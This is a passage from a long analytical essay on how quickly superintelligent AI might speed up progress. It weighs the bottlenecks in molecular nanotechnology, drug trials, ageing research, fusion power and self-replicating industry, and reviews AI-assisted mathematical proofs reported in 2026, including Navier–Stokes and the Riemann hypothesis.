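titotal and Kokotajlo agree that clever ideas would not be the main bottleneck. titotal thinks experiments would be, because human laboratory workers can only work at human speed and a fully automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thinks a million superintelligences with the support of a cooperative nation might build one in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Much of their disagreement about nanotechnology is therefore about how fast someone could build and equip such a laboratory.

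### Starting from proteins

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence would design proteins that assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine, have a commercial laboratory make the proteins, and use the machine to build a better one from stronger materials. After a few generations it would have full molecular nanotechnology. This approach mostly avoids microscope tips. A commenter under *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong, traces this version back at least ten years. The proposal resembles the route Drexler recommended in his letters to Smalley, which also begins with self-assembly and gains control in stages. But Drexler expected a large, coordinated engineering programme, while Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need very few attempts.

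The first stage has become more plausible. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction. Their measured structures closely matched the designs, but the team still had to make and test candidates to find the ones that worked well.

However, a good enzyme is only one part of a machine. The hardest stage is probably the move from proteins to stiff materials such as diamond, where Smalley's questions about water and unwanted reactions apply again. titotal doubts that proteins would help much there, because a tool that sticks to its neighbour will still stick when a flexible protein holds it, and a microscope can already position a tool more precisely than a protein can.

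### Whether one attempt could be enough

To finish within weeks, a superintelligence would have to get nearly everything right the first time. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a 2023 post, argues that this is unrealistic even if such machines are possible. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works on the first attempt because the manufacturer has already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of molecular machine parts with known behaviour. Compiling one would require making the parts, seeing how they fail and trying again, which would probably take years in first-rate laboratories, according to the post.

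The head of a company that is trying to build Drexler's technology took the same side in an online debate. He would presumably like simulation to be enough, but he said existing programs are far too inaccurate to plan the reactions he needs, and that some published reaction sequences had failed when people tried them. Accurate quantum calculations need so much more computation as the system gets larger that he expects researchers to improve less demanding methods by comparing them with experiments. There is no archive of measured diamondoid parts like the protein archive that AlphaFold could learn from.

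Some of his technical claims are overstated. He said the most common quantum method ignores the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, but chemists have had workable corrections for this since the 2000s. His point about missing data is stronger, because a correction that works for familiar molecules may fail on an unfamiliar surface.

One of the replies' three main points is that the limits of today's software are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could write. A reply under the post about nanobots adds that reasoning from such limits would have led people in 2008 to call protein structure prediction hopeless, even for a superintelligence, yet ordinary machine learning managed much of it. This is a fair warning against confident claims of impossibility, but AlphaFold depended on existing data, and the comparison doesn't show that similar data exist for nanotechnology.

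A designer needs only one design that works, so it could keep to parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. It might then need careful simulation only for a few basic parts, and simpler calculations for everything made from them. This argument is persuasive once those basic parts exist, but how to find them is disputed.

A single attempt can contain many experiments. A design that depends on 20 untested predictions, each 90% reliable, has only a 12% chance of working. But if the superintelligence orders 20 different designs at once, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works rises to about 92%. The assumption of independence is weak, because designs produced by the same faulty simulation could all fail for the same reason. The superintelligence would do better to use the first batch to find out where its predictions go wrong, but it would then need a second batch.

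### Ten thousand scientists and a billion years

In the debate with the company head, another commenter asked whether 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers could design nanotechnology that worked the first time if they were immortal, had perfect memories and could think for a billion years. They could use as much computing as a future AI might have, which the commenter put at 10^30 operations in total, but could do almost no experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance and suggested that a superintelligence might be more capable still.

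The company head answered that they would certainly fail. He compared their task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which nobody can work out however long they think. The comparison is unfair because the scientists have no information about his fingers, but they do know the equations of quantum mechanics, which largely determine how two molecules will react. Their difficulty would be working out what the equations imply, and they might find shortcuts in a billion years.

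The commenter also thought that such a team, given everything people had written by 1900, could probably have designed nearly all modern inventions without experiments. The company head replied that the commenter was picking inventions we already know to be possible. Nuclear reactors are an especially difficult case, because in 1900 nobody had discovered the neutron or measured how uranium absorbs it. Aeroplanes seem much easier. The scientists would do best where the relevant laws and materials were already familiar.

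Even if the 40% estimate is right, it is little evidence of how soon a real AI could succeed. Ten thousand people thinking for a billion years do 10 trillion person-years of work. At 10 million person-years a year, the smallest version of Amodei's country of geniuses would need a million years to do as much. The larger version in his 2026 essay would need 20,000 years. To succeed much sooner than that, an AI would have to think much better than the scientists in the thought experiment, not just faster or in greater numbers.

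### How well the example represents other technologies

The strongest argument for solutions within days to months is that self-copying machines could multiply quickly once the first one worked. The argument that the first one would work after a single round of experiments is much weaker. The history of the field supports the sceptics' claim that small practical problems, such as a blunt microscope tip, can defeat a good theoretical plan. But too few people have tried for that history to show that the work would take at least several decades.

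A compressed century fits the available guesses better. If the technology is possible and would take people 60 years, research at ten times the present pace would take six. This roughly matches the "few years" that Kokotajlo considers about as likely as not, but it is at least as uncertain as titotal's 60-year figure.

Molecular nanotechnology is also an unusual case, so neither side can safely generalise from it. A laboratory could test whether a molecule has bonded without following patients for years, and it could run many such tests at once. A working nanofactory could help make the next one, which would shorten the usual delay between a prototype and wide use. A fusion plant can't build another fusion plant, and a treatment for ageing would still need trials on volunteers. But physicists have already produced fusion reactions in the laboratory and have decades of measurements to work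 from, while nobody has yet performed the basic operations of a diamondoid nanofactory.

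## How far trials, reactors and factories can be hurried

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so estimates of how long one would take are guesses. But drug companies know how long each stage of testing takes, and physicists have been building experimental fusion machines since the 1950s. Their records help us separate the time spent thinking from the time spent waiting, and judge how much of the waiting is unavoidable.

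### Where the years go in drug development

To develop a drug, researchers choose a target in the body, look for a molecule that acts on it and test candidates on cells and animals. Trials in people follow, usually in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage on a few dozen volunteers. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands. A regulator then reviews the results.

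*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time for a drug to go from Phase I to approval at about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020. Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and regulatory review 1.3. Estimates vary with which drugs researchers count, and the paper also cites a study with a median of 8.3 years. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, gives a median of 10 years for 2025.

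Suppose, more generously, that a drug takes three years to design and seven to test and approve. If AI speeds up design 100-fold, that stage takes 11 days. The drug still takes just over seven years, so the whole process is only 1.4 times as fast, in line with Amdahl's law. The gain is much larger if the trials get shorter too.

| Trials and approval take | Total time, with design 100 times as fast | Gain over ten years |
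|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Just over 7 years | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 years | Just over 3.5 years | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 1 year and 11 days | 9.7 times |
| 7 months | About 7.4 months | 16 times |

FDAnews (2021) reports that COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months to go from the start of trials to emergency authorisation. Other vaccines approved in the previous five years had taken a median of 9 years and 4 months.

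Design took almost none of that time. Moderna and the American National Institutes of Health finished designing their vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the American regulator authorised the vaccine in December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved only those few days, although the quick design relied on decades of earlier research.

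The 1.4-fold figure probably understates the value of better design, because it is based on a single drug that succeeds. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade body, reports that in the same decade a drug in Phase I had a 7.9% chance of eventual approval. Researchers who tested one candidate after another would need about 13 attempts on average to get one approval, but only two if AI raised the chance to 50%. Companies test many candidates at once and drop most failures early, so the actual time saved would be smaller. It could still be large for a disease like Alzheimer's, where a failed theory can set the field back many years.

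Design also matters more over a longer timescale. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years between the start of research on a new technology and the first approved drug that used it. Trials and approval took about eight of those years. If AI did the other 28 years of work 100 times as fast, the whole process would be more than four times as fast. But only part of that earlier work was thinking, because much of it was laboratory experiments.

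### Why trials are slow

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo rejects Amodei's idea that better drugs would cut trials to about a year. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for side effects to develop, however confident they are in a drug.

Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, gives osteoporosis as an example. Scientists can test drugs for this bone disease on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that about 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidate drugs remain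 in late-stage development.

This shows that a reliable drug can still need a slow trial, but a much *stronger* drug would need less time. In a trial with two equal groups, the number of fractures that researchers need to see before the result is clear is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

where $h$ is the fracture rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. The 42 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 10,000 people take part, and 2% of those without the drug have a fracture each year.

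| Share of fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | About 840 | Almost five years |
| Half | About 90 | About seven months |
| Four-fifths | About 16 | About seven weeks |

Amodei is therefore right that trials could quickly show the benefit of excellent drugs. Showing that the drugs are safe is harder to speed up, because a side effect that takes three years to appear can't be detected sooner.

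Much of the waiting has little to do with biology. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that researchers took a median of more than 16 months to enrol a trial's patients in 2025. IQVIA's *Global trends in R and D 2025* (2025) reports that gaps between trials added about 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. If three successive trials each took 16 months to enrol their patients, recruitment and gaps would take up more than five of the ten years. Removing them would save less than that, because researchers treat the first patients while they recruit the rest.

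The COVID-19 trials avoided much of this delay. Companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. The virus was also spreading so quickly that Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial recorded 170 cases in under four months. Even a perfectly organised trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would have to wait much longer for that many cases.

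Surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the final outcome, can shorten the biological part of the wait. For example, a trial can measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which about 92% of American approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment, which the study attributed to their shorter trials.

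Accelerated approval doesn't guarantee speed. The lung cancer drug adagrasib, which was approved this way, took only 2.9 years from its first trial to an application for approval, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. But 19 other drugs with accelerated approval took a median of 7.2 years, the same as rare-disease drugs in general. Getting a regulator to accept a surrogate can also be slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process more than any gap in the science.

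### Amodei's promise to investors

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a video for investors before its planned stock-market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", Financial Express reported.

Dave Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that this would be amazing but was unlikely. He called "randomized human proof" the "long pole in the tent", meaning that trials take longer than anything else. Marcus (2026), *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, quotes both Ricks and the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in medicine but called the ten-year goal impossible. Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of AI companies. NDTV reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has dismissed such timelines as "complete BS", but does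 not date the remark.

The usual length of drug trials supports the critics. A drug that entered trials in November 2026 and took the median ten years would be approved just as Amodei's decade ended. His forecast can therefore come true only if most of the cures are already in trials or trials become much faster. "Relics of the past" also implies wide use, which can come long after a treatment exists. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case of smallpox was in 1977.

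Amodei was more cautious a few months before his November forecast. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he told the medical news outlet STAT in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, by Kalinic, reports that he wrote in August that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliché than it is inspiring". Anthropic was selling shares when he made the November forecast, and it has started its own drug discovery work. Drug company executives have an interest too, since their companies' value depends partly on drug development remaining difficult.

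Their objection is strong against the date but weaker against Amodei's general view that trials could become faster, because much of the current delay comes from recruitment and organisation.

### Waiting to see whether people age more slowly

Ageing is an especially hard case because a treatment's effect on survival builds up slowly. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug halves the rate at which people age from 70 onwards. After one year, the treated group has aged half a year less than the untreated group, so its risk of death is only 4% lower. After eight years the gap is four years, and the risk is 29% lower.

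The formula for fractures can be adapted to count deaths. For a trial of 10,000 people who start at 70 with a 2% yearly risk of death, it suggests that the benefit of this drug would become clear after about seven years. A drug that slowed ageing by only a tenth would need about 18 years. Teslo says such trials would take decades, which is roughly right for a modest treatment but too pessimistic for a very powerful one. Directly confirming Amodei's lifespan of 150 years would still take 80 years in people who are now 70.

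A biomarker of ageing, a measure of how quickly someone is ageing, might reduce the wait to a year or two. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, but they can disagree. In an American trial called CALERIE, volunteers tried to eat a quarter fewer calories for two years. When researchers later applied several clocks to stored blood samples, one indicated that ageing had slowed by 2 to 3%, while two others showed no significant change.

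To find out which clock to trust, researchers need evidence on whether people whose clocks slow down after treatment live longer. A superintelligence might find a better biomarker in existing data, but it would still need this evidence. Frozen blood from old trials could supply some of it without waiting for a new trial, if one of those old trials happened to test a treatment that slows ageing. Once researchers had validated a biomarker for one kind of treatment, they could test similar drugs much faster.

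Counting illnesses as well as deaths would also shorten trials. A proposed American trial would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years to see whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays several diseases of old age.

### What stands between fusion and the grid

A fusion plant would heat forms of hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees, so that their nuclei join and release energy. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility in California used a laser pulse of about 2.1 megajoules to produce 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. But the laser drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from producing net electricity. Many other projects use magnets to hold the hot gas, or plasma, in place.

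| Project | Purpose | Position and plans at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, an international project in France | Tenfold energy gain in the plasma, with no electricity | Under assembly; research from 2034, and operation with full fusion fuel from 2039 |
| SPARC, by Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts | Energy gain in a much smaller machine | Under construction; first operation in 2027 |
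| ARC, by the same company in Virginia | A 400-megawatt power plant | Planned for the early 2030s |
| Orion, by Helion in Washington State | Electricity for Microsoft | Site work under way; first power in 2028 |

Better knowledge can shorten construction by allowing a smaller reactor. The fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field allows about 16 times as much power. SPARC's designers used a newer type of superconductor to get more than twice ITER's field, and their machine needs only about a fortieth of the plasma volume. But physicists discovered the first superconductors of this type in 1986, and manufacturers needed decades to learn how to make long, reliable tapes from them.

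Materials remain a major unsolved problem for fusion. Fusion produces fast neutrons that knock atoms in the reactor's wall out of place, and nobody has a neutron source that can give materials the dose they would receive over years in a power plant. Spain is building one, called IFMIF-DONES, for use in the 2030s. If a wall has to last five years and the source damages it at the same rate as a reactor, the test takes five years. A superintelligence could choose better alloys to test or design a stronger source, but a stronger source wouldn't save any time until it was built.

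Fuel is another problem, because most designs use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that barely exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would use about 56 kilograms a year, which is more than the world's civilian stock. It would therefore have to make its own tritium from lithium around the plasma, and nobody has yet done this at the necessary scale.

The need for tritium could also limit how quickly fusion plants can be added. A plant that made 5% more tritium than it used would gain about 2.8 kilograms a year. If a new plant needed 5 kilograms to start, which is within the wide range of estimates, the first plant would take about two years to supply it. A better design might produce a larger surplus or need less tritium to start.

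The cost is also unknown, because it depends on how often parts fail and how long they take to replace inside a radioactive machine. Construction times depend heavily on organisation. Chinese companies often finish a fission reactor in five to six years, while the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, each took more than ten.

AI could supply better plasma models, magnets and fuel systems early on, since these depend mainly on knowledge. Testing materials, building the plant and learning what breaks would take longer. Even if a superintelligence produced an excellent design in a day, a builder who matched China's record for building fission plants would need at least five years to finish the first fusion plant.

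### Factories that build factories

Construction might go much faster if robots could build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. They think AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, molecular nanotechnology might produce machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

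Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar rate for robot factories. He calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it used its output to make more machines, factories and power plants. His data come from US government tables for 2017 that list what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns.

Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them, but robots would remove that limit. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces workers who cost $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work, although this leaves out electricity, repairs and computing.

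| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Present methods, fully automated | About one year |
| With construction delays | Well under two years |
| With only half of output reinvested | About 20 months |
| Without fossil fuels, at today's costs | Close to two years |

Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few tools for making them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled yearly, it would reach eight times its present level after about seven years.

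Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms were produced in 2025. Humanoid production is doubling every six months, and robotic arm production every eight years. If humanoid production kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 16 million a year by 2030, but Epoch AI warns that rapid doubling is much easier to sustain from a small base.

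In reply to objections, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost their other tasks could move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This would not work nearly as well if the remaining task required a skill that takes ten years to acquire. He also points out that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher extraction costs would do little to slow growth. Oil would run short, but industry could switch to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants.

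A more serious weakness is that the tables describe factories that already work. They record what an experienced chip manufacturer buys, but the staff of a new factory with the same equipment can spend months or years learning to produce chips without too many defects. Much of that knowledge is not in any table, so AI would have to work it out or copy it from existing plants. But Binder also assumes no new technology, which could make his estimate too slow.

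A doubling time of one or two years is much more consistent with a compressed century than with a transformation within days or months. More robots would help companies build a thousand fusion plants once the first one worked, but would do much less to shorten a five-year materials test or show sooner that a drug was safe.

### Limits that people may choose to keep

Regulatory review takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years from the start of a drug's trials to its approval, so instant review would make the process 1.14 times as fast. Regulators affect speed much more through the evidence they require before and during trials. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. Teslo says this lets researchers begin treatment about twice as fast as in the United States, though the figure comes from informal interviews.

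Some delays protect people from mistakes nobody predicted. In 2006, six men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within about an hour, and all of them suffered organ failure. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. European regulators now expect researchers to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. A superintelligence might have predicted the danger, but regulators would need a long record of correct predictions before they could safely drop the wait.

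Consent also limits speed. Deliberately infecting volunteers, as a British team did with COVID-19 in 2021, can speed up the testing of some vaccines. But researchers can't force people to take part, and many people would object to such a trial for a disease with no reliable treatment. A society could allow riskier experiments to get cures sooner, but it could reasonably refuse.

Human institutions would also have to make far more decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Officials could use AI to read applications, but elected representatives and the public would still need time to decide which risks to accept.

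Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it. He argues that if one American state banned robot factories, investors could build them in another, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. This is plausible for goods companies can make anywhere and sell abroad. It is weaker for medicines, because a company that tests a drug under loose rules may still have to satisfy stricter regulators before selling it in their countries.

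Governments can also remove limits that no longer seem useful. In 2023, the American nuclear regulator decided to license fusion machines under rules similar to those for particle accelerators, rather than the stricter rules for fission reactors.

| Problem | Thinking time | Waiting time | What could shorten the thinking | What could shorten the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug | Three years in the worked example, though some of this is laboratory work | About 7 to 10 years of trials and approval | AI that designs and selects better molecules | Stronger drugs, surrogate endpoints, faster recruitment and overlapping phases |
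| A treatment for ageing | Unknown, because there is no agreed theory | About 7 years for a very strong treatment and 18 for a weak one, on the assumptions above | Better use of existing biological data | A validated biomarker, stored samples, and counting illnesses as well as deaths |
| A first commercial fusion plant | Unknown; the plasma, walls and fuel system all need better designs | At least five years to build, plus years of materials testing | Better models of plasma and materials | Smaller machines, stronger neutron sources and simpler licensing |
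| Automated industry | Fairly little, if existing production methods are enough | About four years for electricity to double at first, then one to two years per doubling | AI engineers who design robots and factories | More reinvestment, faster construction and new production methods |

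## What AI systems have achieved in science so far

Drug trials, reactors and factories involve long waits, while a computer can check a mathematical proof within hours of its being written. If waiting limits progress, AI should by now have achieved much more in mathematics than in laboratory science. The record up to December 2026 allows a rough test of this, but it is only partial evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since no present system is far ahead of people in virtually every field.

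### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Engineers compute approximate solutions every day, but nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that the equations would give an infinite speed at some point after a finite time. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that such a blowup is possible. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the work. About 100 agents, copies of an AI model that act on their own and message one another, first spent 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours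 and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Navier–Stokes agents worked about 880,000 hours in total, as many as one person working full time would in 440 years.

According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof describes a vortex that spirals towards a point and speeds up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel out, so the external force on the fluid can remain smooth.

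That force is controversial. Proving any one of four statements listed by the Clay Institute would settle its problem. Statements C and D allow an external force, and OpenAI says it proved both. But most specialists want to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem unsolved. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can work only with a contrived force unlike anything in nature. Genewein and colleagues are therefore precise in calling the result a proof for the "forced" problem. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) is also defensible, because the official wording permits a force.

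OpenAI first checked the proof itself in Lean and published the code so that others could repeat the check. Two days after the announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had yet verified the proof independently. By 21 September, Howlett had written that it had "unambiguously" solved the Clay Institute's version of the problem. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

The agents could also follow a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing, which builds a force that triggers a blowup. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then applied the method to the Euler equations with help from AI. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that the two had solved a Millennium problem. The rumour was false, but it gave OpenAI a useful hint that a solution was within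 reach. The result is good evidence that AI can finish a promising line of work in days, but much weaker evidence that AI could have started that work unaided.

### Hundreds of manuscripts in one batch

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that the same unreleased model had written. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that mathematicians may need some time to confirm them all.

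One manuscript, from OpenAI, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The positions of these "zeros" determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a family of trivial ones, every zero has the same value, 1/2, for a quantity called its real part. Mathematicians knew that no zero has a real part of 1 or more, but they couldn't exclude zeros arbitrarily close to 1. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

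*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) offers another proof of a result of this kind. Its author reports supplying the idea and then improving the first proof, which OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote.

Epoch AI's test on 68 open problems gives a better idea of how often AI fails than a batch of successes does. The problems come from the large collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of them, or about 3%. An effort on the scale of OpenAI's 10,000 agents might have solved more. Still, AI failed to solve most of these problems, even though the answers would be easy to check.

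### The Riemann hypothesis

Progress towards Riemann's conjecture had been slow. Between 1974 and 2020 mathematicians raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from one third to five-twelfths. *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper in which Alpöge and R. Furman raised it to more than two-thirds. Anthropic credited Claude, its AI model, with the improvement. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the conjecture for every zero, along with the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis.

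Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a tool from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the tool with a sequence of transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

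Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Such a proof can still be wrong, for example if the code states a slightly different problem. Volunteers checked for such faults within a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities around Lean and its standard mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the result.

| Possible fault | How the volunteers checked for it |
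|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code does not run properly | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same output |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| The checking program has a bug | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

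*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports Rubinstein's own check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written checker found no errors. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed the result.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that Lean can check an AI model's proofs without circularity because the two work very differently. The model is statistical, while Lean's checker is a small conventional program that applies fixed rules of logic. A bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in another that somebody else wrote in a different programming language. The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong, even though nobody has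 read the whole proof.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge had written that a full text would exceed 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure, but he later called it a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein had checked this version by the next day. He is writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page November draft still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

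Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%") mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI largely wrote and no person has fully reviewed. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* ("The Riemann hypothesis explained to human beings", 2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central argument.

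Official recognition will take longer still. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The institute therefore can't consider a prize before the end of 2028.

### How much faster this was

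According to MeteoWeb, the work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The conjecture was 167 years old, which is about 1,450 times as long, but this ratio doesn't show how much faster AI was than people. Few mathematicians worked on the problem directly, because they saw no clear way to solve it, and nobody knows when people would have succeeded. The six weeks also exclude the time Alpöge had spent thinking about the problem since he was a student.

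A better comparison is with expert forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the Riemann proof counts, this happened fourteen years before the deadline. The panel presumably thought it much less likely by 2026, though the early result doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong. These results also make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine familiar ideas in unimportant ways.

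Both results solve theoretical problems without providing a design or a prototype, and they have had little effect on technology so far. Engineers who simulate the flow of air over a wing gain nothing from a blowup that requires a contrived force. International Business Times notes that the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Many theorems that depended on it are now proved, but people who needed it for practical work could already assume it was true.

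The proofs support one premise of the view that a superintelligence would need only days to months to solve long-standing technological problems. A problem that people have failed to solve for generations may need only more or better thought, which a machine may be able to supply in weeks. A laboratory problem might be different, because solving it may require facts that nobody has discovered yet.

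### Drugs that AI helped to design

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could compress a decade of drug discovery into weeks, according to NDTV. The best-documented example so far took longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. It also used AI to design a drug that blocks TNIK, now called rentosertib. Insilico says it needed about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, a stage that often takes three or four years. The company still had to make and test molecules in the laboratory.

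In a Phase II trial, 71 patients in China then took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were only somewhat more common on the higher doses than on placebo, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
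|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98 ml | +11 to +186 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20 ml | −116 to +76 ml |

The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, with a margin of error of roughly 130 ml, so chance could explain it. Even if the benefit is real, twelve weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico gave the first dose in mid-2023 and announced results in November 2024, so this small trial took about as long as designing the drug.

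*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the clinical trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. The comparison below uses BIO's figures for all drugs from 2011 to 2020.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | All drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

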